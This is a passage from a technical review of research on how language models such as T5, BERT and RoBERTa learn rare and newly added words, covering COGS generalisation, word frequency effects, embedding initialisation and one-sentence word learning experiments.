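The mix of words probably differs as well. Three of the 15 exposure examples show a word by itself, with no sentence context to repeat. The other 12, at 1,000 sentences each, would give exactly 12,000. If Kim and colleagues built the test that way, half of its controlled words are verbs, compared with 7 of the 18 lexical types. Verbs may well be harder in these experiments. "Blessed" and "bless" probably got different new tokens. If they also got different strings, the model could copy an invented noun from the sentence but had to recall an invented verb from memory.

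So easier sentences could be masking a modest contextual loss for invented spellings. But differences between the sentences can't explain why invented spellings and new embeddings gave different results, because every row of the table uses the same two sets of sentences. Switching from one set to the other lowered the score by 42 points for randomly initialised embeddings but did not lower it for invented spellings.

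### A hundred examples instead of one

If a model makes more errors on an unfamiliar word wherever it appears, the obvious explanation is that one example is too few. Kim and Linzen tested this in the original COGS study, using models without pretraining. They raised the number of different exposure examples for each controlled word from 1 to 100 and kept the generalisation set the same. "Hedgehog" was then a common word in training, but it still never appeared there as an object.

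| Type | Transformer, 1 example | Transformer, 100 | LSTM (one direction), 1 example | LSTM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole generalisation set | 35% | 63% | 32% | 54% |
| Subject to object, common noun | 31% | 86% | 18% | 91% |
| Object to subject, common noun | 87% | 86% | 51% | 97% |
| Active to passive | 99% | 99% | 48% | 100% |
| Lone verb to infinitive ("to ...") | 0% | 89% | 7% | 21% |
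| Lone noun to subject | 17% | 83% | 3% | 0% |
| Lone name to object | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The bidirectional LSTM improved even more, from 16% to 50%. On the 18 lexical types, the Transformer's average rose from about 41% to 73%, but all three models stayed at or near zero on the structural types.

Accuracy on objects nearly tripled when models saw a word such as "hedgehog" as a subject 100 times, even though those examples give no direct evidence about the word as an object. Learning a word better in its old position evidently helps a model use it in a new one, so some errors that seem to come from the new context must come from not having learned the word well enough.

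More examples did not always help, however. Both LSTMs still scored between 0 and 5% on nouns and names that appeared in training only in isolation. Lake and Baroni's models had failed in the same way on "jump", even though it made up a tenth of all training presentations. Repeating these words did not help because they never appeared in a sentence. The Transformer learned to use the isolated nouns anyway, but still struggled with names.

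One exposure example per word was not necessarily too few. With that number, Csordás and colleagues' retuned Transformer, also without pretraining, reached about 95% on the lexical types. Better training settings raised accuracy more than adding 99 examples per word had. The pretrained BART gained only about five points from the same 99 additional examples, though the words were ordinary English ones.

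### How many occurrences does a verb need in pretraining?

COGS words are rare in a small artificial dataset. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) varied the frequency of real words in pretraining. They tested whether BERT, an early Transformer from Google that learns by filling in hidden words, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Given "The section ... nothing to the info", for example, the model should prefer "adds" to "add". The models are old, but few experiments control a model's training data so exactly.

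Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, such as "marry" and "emphasize", and removed every sentence containing them from a Wikipedia corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. They put back just enough sentences for each verb form to occur a fixed number of times, and pretrained BERT from scratch for each of nine frequencies between 1 and 10,000. The test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so the subject was the only clue to the right verb form. The table shows error rates; guessing would give 50%.

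| Occurrences of each verb form | Subject and verb had occurred together | Subject and verb had never occurred together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 30 | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

In the last column, the error rate falls by more than 35 points as the verb becomes more frequent. For verbs with 10 or more occurrences, the columns differ by less than three points. (The 63.4% figure comes from only 672 test sentences.) The error rate therefore depended heavily on how often the verb appeared in BERT's training data, and hardly at all on whether it appeared there with that particular subject.

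This is weaker support for rarity over novelty than it looks, because the novelty here is mild. The verb is still used as a verb after a subject, as it was in pretraining, and only the subject it is paired with changes. The experiment therefore resembles the familiar-context test more than the generalisation set.

Wei and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property out of a model's internal vectors, to find out what BERT had failed to learn about rare verbs. One probe predicted from the sentence whether a singular or a plural verb was needed, and its accuracy did not depend on the verb's frequency. Another predicted whether a verb form was singular or plural, and it made many more errors on rare verbs. The sum of the two probes' error rates was close to BERT's own error rate. Wei and colleagues infer that BERT had learned the agreement rule but often had not learned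 which form of a rare verb was singular and which was plural. They estimate that BERT needed 10 to 100 examples to learn this, although one sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is plural.

BERT also made more errors when the competing form of the verb was common, which does not fit this account. In the unmodified corpus, "combat" is about 100 times as frequent as "combats", and BERT got "combats" wrong 80% of the time. When Wei and colleagues held the frequency of the correct form constant and raised that of its competitor, errors increased, even though the probe recovered the verb's number as well as before. A model can apparently encode which form is right and still produce a more common one. The LSTMs that replaced "blessed" with "inflated" for a balloon in COGS may have made a similar error.

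### Nouns are different

In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, published a year earlier, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) found no such effect for nouns. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL on ten kinds of sentence involving agreement or reflexive pronouns ("The lawyers said the defendant incriminated himself"). Some nouns were reliably harder than others across tasks and models, but frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation. The models did no worse on nouns that occurred about 100 times than on nouns that occurred a million times. Wei and colleagues found the same for the nouns in their test sentences.

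One likely reason for the contrast is that both studies of nouns provide little evidence about words with fewer than 100 occurrences, the range where performance on verbs improved fastest. The role of the word may also matter. In BERT's agreement test, the noun is part of the input and the model has to supply the verb, so a poorly learned verb hurts performance more than a poorly learned noun. In COGS, the model has to both read the new word and write it in the logical form.

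### Rarity affects meaning more than grammar

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) examined words that appear as rarely as once in the training text. It used 16 small models from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. Half were trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Because the training text is public, the researchers could count how often each word appears and build a test around the rare ones.

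In each item, a model should assign a higher probability to a correct sentence than to one with the wrong word in it. There are three tasks:

- WordSwap tests meaning by exchanging two words of similar frequency, as in "The boat is sleeping on the mat".
- InflectionSwap exchanges two forms of the same word, as in "He couldn't sleeping last night".
- AgreementSwap tests agreement, as in "The strategists analyzes".

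For WordSwap, Algayres and colleagues kept only items that a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, could solve when given one training sentence in which "blick" replaced the rare word. One sentence therefore contained enough information to solve each item, at least by a capable model.

| Task | Fall in accuracy from most frequent to rarest words, 10M-word models | Same, 100M-word models |
|---|---|---|
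| WordSwap (meaning) | 32 points | 29 points |
| InflectionSwap (word form) | 20 points | 18 points |
| AgreementSwap (agreement) | 13 points | 8 points |

Accuracy was lower for rare words on every task, but the drop was two to four times as large for meaning as for agreement. For the models trained on 100 million words, the correlation between frequency and agreement accuracy was only 0.48 and not statistically significant. Average accuracy was above chance even for words that had occurred only once, so that one occurrence, or the fragments that make up the word, provided some useful information.

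COGS doesn't require a model to know that a hedgehog is a small animal with spines, so the grammatical tasks in LongTail-Swap are the better guide to how much a word's rarity should lower accuracy on COGS. Rarity lowers accuracy less on those tasks than on the tasks that test word meaning. The percentages on the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because a model can get half of the LongTail-Swap items right by guessing, whereas COGS requires a whole logical form without an error.

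Corpus size also mattered. Models trained on 100 million words learned a word with a given number of occurrences better, on average, than models trained on 10 million. The larger corpus contained no more examples of that word, so the benefit must have come from learning the rest of the language better. The number of occurrences therefore only partly predicts how hard a word will be.

Algayres and colleagues also trained one network design on the same text, divided into tokens in different ways. After training on 10 million words, the version that read single characters averaged 82% across the three tasks. Versions that read word fragments scored 74% and 77%, and the one with a separate token for every word scored 72%. The character model's advantage came from the grammatical tasks, where its accuracy fell only slightly for rare words. Algayres and colleagues suggest that it can recognise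 endings such as "-ed" and "-s" on a word it barely knows. A model with whole-word tokens can't see these endings, so it has to learn everything about a word from that word's occurrences. This fits T5's better scores on spelled-out words but can't fully explain them, because "bahufowu" has no English ending to recognise.

### Common verbs left out of fine-tuning

A recent experiment seems to be evidence that the difficulty is not the word's rarity. Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to detect whether a verb is used metaphorically, as in "The committee absorbed the cost". They removed all examples of 30 verbs from the fine-tuning data and compared the model's performance on those verbs with its performance on 30 that remained. As with "hedgehog" in ordinary COGS, the held-out verbs had appeared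 in the model's pretraining data, but fine-tuning gave it no examples of them.

The model's F1 score was 0.67 on the held-out verbs and 0.82 on the verbs that remained in fine-tuning. (F1 combines the share of real metaphors that the model finds with the share of its findings that are right. Guessing would score about 0.5.) Among the held-out verbs, the correlation between frequency and performance was −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the verbs that remained in fine-tuning, it was 0.42. Greater exposure in pretraining seems to have helped only when fine-tuning also covered the verb.

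This result is weak evidence about rare words because none of the held-out verbs is rare. They include "go", "make" and "find", and even less common ones such as "regard" and "reduce" must appear a huge number of times in pretraining text. The frequencies are also estimates from other corpora, and 30 verbs is a small sample for a correlation.

The task also lets a model avoid the problem by ignoring the verb. When Kurtyigit and colleagues hid the verb, the model scored 0.68 on the held-out verbs, as good as with the verb visible, so it was judging these sentences almost entirely by their context. A semantic parser can't do that, because its answer has to contain the word.

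### Equally rare words with different results

Rarity explains part of the loss. Models learn little about a verb's form from one or two occurrences, and extra examples of a word in its old position can improve its use in a new one. But rarity can't explain why T5 did much worse in new contexts when words had new embeddings than when they had invented spellings, because the two kinds of word were equally rare. T5 represented them differently, since pretraining had shaped the vectors for the pieces of "bahufowu" but not the vector for w0.

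## Does pretraining help or harm the use of new words?

Pretraining makes T5 much better at using ordinary English words in new positions, but worse at using words with new embeddings. Kim and colleagues studied this harm by varying the amount of pretraining.

Kim and colleagues looked into this harm by varying how much pretraining a model gets.

### Eight amounts of pretraining

To save computing time, they switched to T5-small, the smallest T5 model. They pretrained six copies from random parameters on T5's usual gap-filling task, each with a different sample of English Wikipedia. The samples ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. They also included a T5-small with no pretraining and Google's released version, which was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned each of the eight models on COGS five times, for 500,000 steps, long enough to learn the exposure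 examples perfectly. The controlled words all had new, randomly initialised embeddings.

| Tokens of pretraining data | Whole generalisation set | Familiar contexts | New contexts (lexical types) | Gap between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 90.2% | 87.4% | 2.8 points |
| 1 million | 67.8% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 4.3 |
| 5 million | 60.2% | 72.7% | 70.3% | 2.4 |
| 25 million | 53.8% | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2.4 |
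| 50 million | 51.6% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 8.4 |
| 100 million | 78.7% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 72.2% | 88.3% | 84.2% | 4.1 |
| 1 trillion (released model) | 27.9% | 80.2% | 32.6% | 47.6 |

The overall scores are what the models would get if they failed every structural item. Accuracy falls from 75% to 52% as the pretraining data grow to 50 million tokens, jumps to 79% at 100 million, and then falls to 72% and finally 28%. Kim and colleagues do not explain the jump. It is too large to come from random variation in fine-tuning, since the standard deviation across each model's fine-tuning runs was at most 7 points. It might come from random variation in pretraining, because they seem to have pretrained only one model on each amount of data.

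Two remarks in the paper are inconsistent with its tables. A footnote gives the accuracy with new embeddings as 7.6% for T5-small and 5.9% for T5-base, but the tables give 27.9% and 32.3% for the random start. (T5-base scored 5.9% with leftover vectors, so the footnote may refer to that set-up.) Kim and colleagues also say they used only the random start because choosing between it and the average start had made no meaningful difference in the earlier experiment. But T5-base had scored 32.3% with the random start and 6.0% with the average start. These errors don't affect the scores above, but it is unclear what the curve would look like with a different start.

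### Is this inverse scaling?

Kim and colleagues call their result a case of inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as a model gets more parameters, data or computing power. They report a weak rank correlation of −0.29 between the amount of pretraining data and accuracy on the generalisation set, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The gap between familiar and new contexts grew with the amount of data (correlation 0.45, p < 0.01). They conclude that pretraining damages a model's ability to use a new token in a new context, on top of making new tokens harder to use in general.

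Almost all of this evidence comes from the released model. The average scores of the eight models give a rank correlation of −0.31, close to the published figure, but without the released model it is +0.04, which is almost no relationship. The gap between contexts is 48 points for the released model. For the other seven, it stays between 2 and 8 points and is no larger after 1 billion tokens than after 1 million.

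The released model had a thousand times as much pretraining data as the next one, and Kim and colleagues tested nothing in between. It also learned from web pages instead of Wikipedia. Google had trained it separately, while Kim and colleagues ran the other pretraining themselves and stopped each run once performance on held-out text no longer improved. Any of these differences could have caused the drop, so the experiment shows that this particular pretrained model handles new embeddings badly, but not that accuracy declines as pretraining data grow.

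*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) avoids these problems by comparing copies of the same model that differ only in how much pretraining they have had. It tested each of the eight Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. On five of the twelve tasks, accuracy clearly fell as pretraining went on. One of these tasks requires a famous saying with a different last word, so that "Absence makes the heart grow" has to end in "heavy". More pretraining can therefore make a model worse at some tasks, but nobody appears to have run COGS with new embeddings on such a series of copies.

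*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest that produced eleven tasks on which larger models do worse, and lists the T5 result as a further example. Kim is an author of both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models with more training rely more on what they learned in pretraining. This explanation fits a contest task in which the prompt redefines π as 462 and larger models keep using the usual value. It fits w0 less well, because T5 has no earlier meaning of w0 to fall back on. They also note that on seven of the eleven tasks, accuracy rose again in the largest models of Google's PaLM series, so a downward trend among small models may not continue in larger ones.

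Very long pretraining might also make a small model easier to damage by fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, which has a billion parameters, from different stages of pretraining. After the same fine-tuning on instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters. In controlled runs with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, longer pretraining made fine-tuning do more damage to what a model had already learned.

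T5-small, with about 60 million parameters, is in this range. But a fragile model would probably do worse on every test, and the released T5-small scored 99.9% on the in-distribution test and 80% on the familiar-context test. Its accuracy collapsed only when new tokens appeared in new positions.

### Why do new embeddings fail?

T5-base can write the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers on the lexical types contained at least one. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the token was the right one. There were 21 new tokens, and an answer with w3 in place of w0 would still count towards the 97%.

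T5 could easily confuse the new tokens if their vectors started out almost alike. This is a risk with the average start, which Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, recommended for a different reason. To predict the next token, a model computes a vector h for the text so far and compares it with the vector e of every token in the vocabulary:

`probability of a token = exp(h·e) / Z`

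Here Z is the sum of exp(h·e) over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. If a new token's vector consists of small random numbers, h·e is about 0 and exp(h·e) is about 1. In some models, h·e is a large negative number for every ordinary token, so their exp(h·e) values add up to a tiny number and the new token gets nearly all the probability. Hewitt added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to GPT-2, and the model then continued "Dogs are great because they are" with "Aragorn" and "Frodo" repeatedly.

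Starting the new vector at the average of the n existing ones prevents this. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so

`exp(h·e_average) ≤ Z / n`

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a new token whose embedding starts at the average of the existing ones gets at most about 1/50,000 of the probability, so the model's other predictions hardly change. Hewitt tested this by adding 100 words to four models and training them for 500 steps. Three of the models adapted to the new text faster with average embeddings than with random ones. The fourth, GPT-2-large, showed no difference, and random embeddings had not disrupted its predictions in the first place.

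The average start has since become standard. *Beyond Initialization Loss* describes it as the default in Hugging Face's Transformers, the library Kim and colleagues used, and *Token Distillation* (2025) cites several studies in which random starts did worse than better-informed ones. It is therefore odd that T5-base did much worse on COGS with the average start than with the random one.

The likely reason is that Hewitt's method protects the model's existing predictions, while COGS requires the model to tell 21 new tokens apart. Hewitt suggests adding a little noise to the average, but in the published code the noise is only about 0.3% of the normal spread of word vectors. If Kim and colleagues used a similar amount, all their new tokens started with nearly identical vectors.

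When the vectors for new tokens all start at the average of the existing ones, they can stay bunched together even after fine-tuning. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, where they added tokens for job candidates or items of clothing to a small Qwen model. Training only the new vectors at first, with the rest of the model frozen, improved most of the recommendation scores.

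T5's leftover vectors may have the same weakness. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, showed that the vectors of tokens that never occur in training tend to drift together. For two such tokens, a training step changes the distance between their vectors as follows:

`new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance`

In this formula, η is the learning rate, r is the maximum length of h, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. λ is the strength of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all parameters a little at each step. As the model learns never to predict the two tokens, p approaches zero, so the bracket drops below 1 and the distance shrinks with every step. The proof covers basic gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues also observed the distance shrinking with AdamW, a more common training method.

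Lazić and colleagues also found it in Gemma 3, a family of Google models with 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction) was 0.78 for unused tokens and 0.09 for ordinary ones. In the largest, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with letters or English adjectives.

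In small models trained from scratch on such puzzles, freezing every vector at its random starting value prevented the drift, and the models solved puzzles containing symbols they had never seen in training. This is the best evidence that similar vectors cause failures, although nobody appears to have made the same measurements in T5.

T5 learned every exposure example perfectly, but it may have done so without telling the new tokens apart. Each exposure example has its own wording, so a model could learn to write w0 whenever the sentence contains "ate the cake". It would then fail when "donut" replaced "cake". T5-base's results fit this explanation, since it got only about 40% of the familiar-context test right with the average start and the leftover vectors, compared with 79% with the random start. Counting how often the model wrote the wrong new token would test this directly.

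The random start also fails in new contexts, even though it gives every token a distinct vector, so similar vectors can't explain that failure. A more plausible cause is that the random vector fits poorly with the rest of the network. Pretraining adjusts a model's layers to vectors arranged with related words close together, and a random vector doesn't follow that arrangement. Fine-tuning includes only one sentence with w0, so the vector needs to change only until the model gets that sentence right, and it doesn't have to become similar to the vectors of other nouns.

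In a network without pretraining, every word starts with a random vector, so a new token starts out no different from the rest. That might be why T5-small scored 87% on the lexical types without pretraining. But this explanation doesn't easily account for the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which scored 92% and 84% even though their layers had also adjusted to English. Perhaps a poor fit between a new word's vector and the pretrained layers matters only after much longer pretraining, but nobody has tested this.

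Orhan obtained a similar result with T5 models that other researchers had pretrained on protein sequences. These models had no vectors for English words, so Orhan gave them T5's English tokenizer and let them learn all the vectors during fine-tuning. The base-sized model scored 16% on COGS, half the score of the same network without pretraining. The version with about 3 billion parameters scored 0%, against 15.5% without pretraining. Pretrained layers can evidently be a worse starting point than random ones. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new vectors, because protein sequences also differ from English in other ways.

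### Pretraining on other languages and on code

Pretraining still seems to help T5-base when the words have invented spellings. The pretrained network got 74% to 80% of the lexical items right, compared with 51% for the same network trained from scratch on the original words. The size of the benefit depends on the comparison, though, because T5-small without pretraining did better than both T5-base networks. Orhan likewise found that larger networks are harder to train from scratch on COGS.

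A model can also benefit from pretraining that didn't include the test words. The clearest case is Orhan's German-to-French translation model, which reached T5-base's score on COGS without any English in its pretraining. Orhan also tested mT5, a version of T5 for 101 languages with less than 5% English in its data, and CodeT5, which was pretrained mostly on computer code and partly on natural language.

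| Pretraining | COGS generalisation set | SCAN "jump" test |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base network, none | 32.3% | 0% |
| T5-base, English | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| mT5-base, 101 languages | 83.4% | 9.7% |
| CodeT5, mostly code | 82.6% | 5.2% |
| Translation network, none | 62.7% | 2.9% |
| Translation network, German to French | 83.4% | 62.7% |

On COGS, the four pretrained models in the table score within a point of one another, just below the highest score possible for a model that fails the structural types. Pretraining on other languages and on code must therefore also provide enough for a model to handle most of the lexical types. A German-to-French translation model's tokenizer presumably breaks "hedgehog" into fragments, much as T5's breaks up "bahufowu". But nearly every other English word is equally unfamiliar to the translation model, whereas "bahufowu" appears among familiar words in T5's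 input.

The scores on "jump" fit less well with Orhan's view that pretraining does more than teach a model which words can replace one another. This test depends most directly on such replacement, and the English model beat mT5 and CodeT5, which are about the same size, by more than 80 points. English is not strictly necessary even on this test, since the translation model rose from 3% to 63% without it. Still, the benefit of pretraining looks much less general on SCAN than on COGS.

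These models differ in more than their pretraining text. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Jackson Petty and two colleagues controlled for this by pretraining otherwise identical 374-million-parameter models on different mixtures of English web text and code. In one series, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0 to 90%. In the other, every mixture had 132 billion tokens of English, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They pretrained five models on each mixture and fine-tuned them on COGS with its original words.

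Pretraining on code made little difference to the lexical types. Models without code scored about 93%, and the fitted trend from no code to all code was an increase of 2.2 points in the first series and 3.0 in the second. Adding more English instead had about the same effect (2.4 points). Code helped much more with structural generalisation in a version of COGS with simpler logical forms, where the trends were increases of 15 and 17 points. It reduced performance on turning active English sentences into passive ones, where the trends were drops of 42 and 26 points. Petty and colleagues therefore think that code helps when the output resembles code. They checked whether the models had merely become better at closing brackets, and in general they had not.

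In the first series, a model with 90% code in its data had a tenth as much English as a model with none, so "hedgehog" probably appeared about a tenth as often in its data, yet its accuracy on the lexical types was no lower. Beyond some point, then, seeing a word more often in pretraining doesn't make a model better at moving it into a new position. But 13 billion tokens of English still contain "hedgehog" many more times than a single exposure example does.

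## What does a model learn about a new word from one or two sentences?

A pretrained model can often work out a new word's grammatical category from a single sentence if it trains on that sentence many times. It can then use the word much as it uses existing words of the same kind. It does far worse when no existing word behaves like the new one.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that freeze a pretrained network and train only the new word's embedding. In the COGS experiments, fine-tuning changed every parameter of T5, so a failure on w0 could come from the word's embedding or from changes elsewhere in the network. In a frozen network only the embedding changes, so the model's ability to use the word in other sentences has to come from what it learned about language in pretraining.

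These tests are also easier than COGS. The model usually only has to give the right word or sentence a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

### Training a single vector

Most of the experiments use BERT, which predicts hidden words. Suppose it has to fill the gap in "The ___ ran" with a new word. As in next-token prediction, the network computes a vector h for the gap and compares it with each token's embedding e. If the new word currently has probability p, one step of basic gradient descent changes its embedding as follows:

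`new e = old e + η(1 − p)h`

Here η is the learning rate. Each step moves e in the direction of h, and pretraining has already tuned h to favour words that fit the gap, which are mostly nouns. The steps shrink as p approaches 1. (The optimisers that researchers use in practice rescale the steps.)

*Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) applies this method to the grammatical gender of new nouns, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses it to steer large models.

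### Noun, verb, adjective or adverb?

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted an experiment with infants. In the original experiment, infants heard new words in a few contexts, and researchers then measured their reactions to sentences that used the words correctly or incorrectly.

BERT-large received two sentences at a time, each with a new word from a different category:

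- A w1 needs two people.
- She w2 at the group.

The two sentences have the same number of words, with the new word in the same place, so its position can't reveal its category. Kim and Smolensky used reserved tokens from BERT's vocabulary for w1 and w2. They trained only the vectors for those two tokens, then compared the words' probabilities in new sentences. The noun w1 should be more probable than w2 in "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___", and the verb w2 should be more probable than w1 in "The colonel ___ us to a hotel".

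BERT did better than chance on all six pairs of categories, with accuracies from 67% for nouns against adverbs to 88% for nouns against verbs. But it learned slowly, needing an average of 51 passes through the two sentences even at a learning rate of about 5, thousands of times higher than usual. Kim and Smolensky also used 200 further sentences to decide which stage of training to test, so the experiment used more data than the phrase "one sentence" suggests, although BERT never trained on those 200.

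Kim and Smolensky warn that a model with an abstract category must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove that it has one. The vector for w1 might be very close to the vector for one existing noun, and BERT would then treat w1 as a copy of that noun. They suggest checking whether a whole region of vectors would work equally well.

### New words move towards familiar ones

Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, ran a check of this kind by plotting BERT's embeddings in two dimensions, including those of 500 familiar words from each category. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. As BERT trained on a sentence with a new noun, the noun's vector moved towards those of familiar nouns, wherever it had started. New words from the other categories also moved towards familiar words in their own categories.

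Misra and Kim then skipped the training. They picked random points from each category's region of the map, converted them back into full embeddings, and assigned them to new tokens. The table compares these tokens with the ones Kim and Smolensky trained.

| Categories to tell apart | Vector trained on one sentence | Vector placed in the region, no training |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88% | 81% |
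| Noun and adjective | 83% | 80% |
| Verb and adjective | 87% | 70% |
| Verb and adverb | 79% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71% | 93% |
| Noun and adverb | 67% | 89% |

Many different points in a region worked, so a new word's vector doesn't have to be next to that of one particular familiar word. The three lowest scores for trained vectors are all in rows with adverbs, and the placed vectors scored 8 to 22 points higher in those cases. BERT could evidently handle a new adverb whose vector was in the right region, but training on one sentence often failed to move it there.

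Misra and Kim take this as support for a middle position in a long dispute over whether language learners store examples and extend them by analogy or form abstract categories. In BERT, something that works like a category seems to arise from the way the examples are arranged. A new word whose vector is close to those of the nouns can function as a noun without being labelled as one, because the rest of the network already processes vectors in that region as nouns.

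T5's vector for w0 may never have reached that region, because fine-tuning could change the rest of the network instead. Nobody appears to have tracked how the vectors moved in T5.

A model taught a new word through text might learn only which words appear near it, for example that "wugs" goes with "are" after reading "these wugs are". Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this by using pictures. They added "wug" and "wugs" to the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images. Each word was a single token, so the model had no access to the "-s". Each word had 15 examples, with captions that differed only in the new word, as in "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". The pictures showed one imaginary creature for "wug" and several for "wugs".

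Both models then preferred "The tiny wug jumps" to "The tiny wug jump" more often than chance, and they did the same for the plural. Accuracy was lower than for real nouns, and it fell as more nouns of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. To see what had changed inside the models, Studdiford and Misra measured how far each vector e had moved along the line from plural to singular nouns:

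`position = e · (s − p) / |s − p|`

In this formula, s is the average vector of the singular nouns and p is the average vector of the plural nouns. The vector for "wug" moved towards the singular nouns and the vector for "wugs" towards the plural ones, whether the models had learned from pictures or from text. Before adding the new words, the researchers had linked parts of the network to number agreement, and these parts also worked for the new words.

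Studdiford and Misra gave the models a favourable start, though, by drawing each new word's vector at random from a distribution with the mean and spread of real nouns' vectors. The words were already roughly noun-like, so the models mainly had to learn whether each was singular or plural.

### Spraying the thax

Knowing that a word is a noun isn't enough to place it correctly in a sentence. Someone who hears "I sprayed the thax onto the door" also knows that "I sprayed the door with the thax" is likely and "I sprayed the thax with the door" is not. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) tested whether models can make this kind of inference, and how general their knowledge is. They distinguish two possibilities, where C and C′ are contexts with a gap for a word:

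`Specific: for every word w, if w fits C, then w fits C′`

`General: for every pair of related contexts C and C′, and every word w, if w fits C, then w fits C′`

A model's knowledge is specific if it has learned, for example, that any word that fits "sprayed the ___ onto the door" also fits "sprayed the door with the ___". Its knowledge is general if it has learned that the object of any active verb, even a new one, can be the subject of the passive.

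Their first experiment tested the specific kind. They added two tokens, THAX and GORX, to BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. THAX was always the thing that someone sprays or loads, and GORX was the place where it ends up. They trained only the vectors for these two tokens. The training set for each model was 12 short sentences with one verb, "spray" or "load", and one word order, such as "I sprayed the THAX onto the door" and "I sprayed the paint onto the GORX".

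The test had 5,616 sentences with eight verbs, including "rub", "pack" and "stuff", in 78 structures. Some were passives and others were questions such as "Which THAX was the GORX sprayed with?" None of the training sentences contained both new words. The models chose the right new word 81% to 89% of the time, and BERT did best. Their accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower when THAX and GORX came in the opposite order from the training sentences.

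The trained vectors suggest how the models did it. THAX ended up closer to mass nouns, which name substances, and GORX closer to count nouns, which name separate things. In further sentences with ambiguous phrasing, the models' predictions for the two new words had correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 with the predictions they had made for similar existing words before training.

Wilson and colleagues point out that a model could succeed this way without relating the two contexts. It may have learned during pretraining that words for substances fit "sprayed the ___ onto the door" and, separately, that they fit "sprayed the door with the ___". Once the model treats THAX like a word for a substance, it can use THAX in both contexts. The same strategy would solve most of the lexical types in COGS.

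Thrush, Wilcox and Levy had earlier found similar results with new verbs in *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020). They trained BERT on one sentence for each verb, with the other content words hidden, as in "The ___ will dax the ___ to the ___". They then tested whether the verb was more probable in the matching construction ("dax the friend the racket") than in unrelated ones. BERT was right 82% of the time across many such pairs of constructions, and nearly always right on about half of the pairs.

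In most of its worst failures, BERT saw a verb with an object and then failed to predict that the verb could also appear without one. It was right only about 25% of the time when generalising from "The boy will dax himself" to "The boy will dax", but about 75% of the time in the other direction. Thrush and colleagues suggest that BERT treats rare verbs as taking an object by default.

### A verb unlike any other

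To test the general kind of knowledge, Wilson and colleagues had to stop the models from relying on similar words. They invented a verb, BLORK, whose typical subjects and objects don't match those of any existing verb. They chose 12 nouns that the models had rated about equally likely to be its subject or its object, and arbitrarily made six of them subjects and six objects. To illustrate what a person could do, they imagine a video game in which players can "blork" only mushrooms, clocks and starfish. A player who hears "I just blorked the mushroom!" would surely accept "The mushroom was just blorked!"

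With the network frozen, the models couldn't learn even the training sentences. No single vector, it seems, could give BLORK such an odd set of subjects and objects. Wilson and colleagues therefore let every parameter change, and added a penalty to keep the models from forgetting the rest of English:

`loss = error on BLORK sentences + 2.5 × drift from the original model on ordinary text`

At each step, they measured the drift by comparing the trained model's predictions with the original model's on 100 new sentences from Wikipedia and books. The training set was also larger, with 288 sentences made from eight sentence frames and 36 combinations of nouns. All of them were active, as in "The [subject] has always BLORKED the [object]".

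The table shows how often the models gave a noun a higher probability in its correct position than in the other. "Subject" and "object" refer to a noun's role in the active sentence, so the object comes first in a simple passive. The last row gives the range for five versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting point.

| Model | Training sentences | Active, subject first | Active, object first | Passive, subject first | Passive, object first |
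|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 76% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
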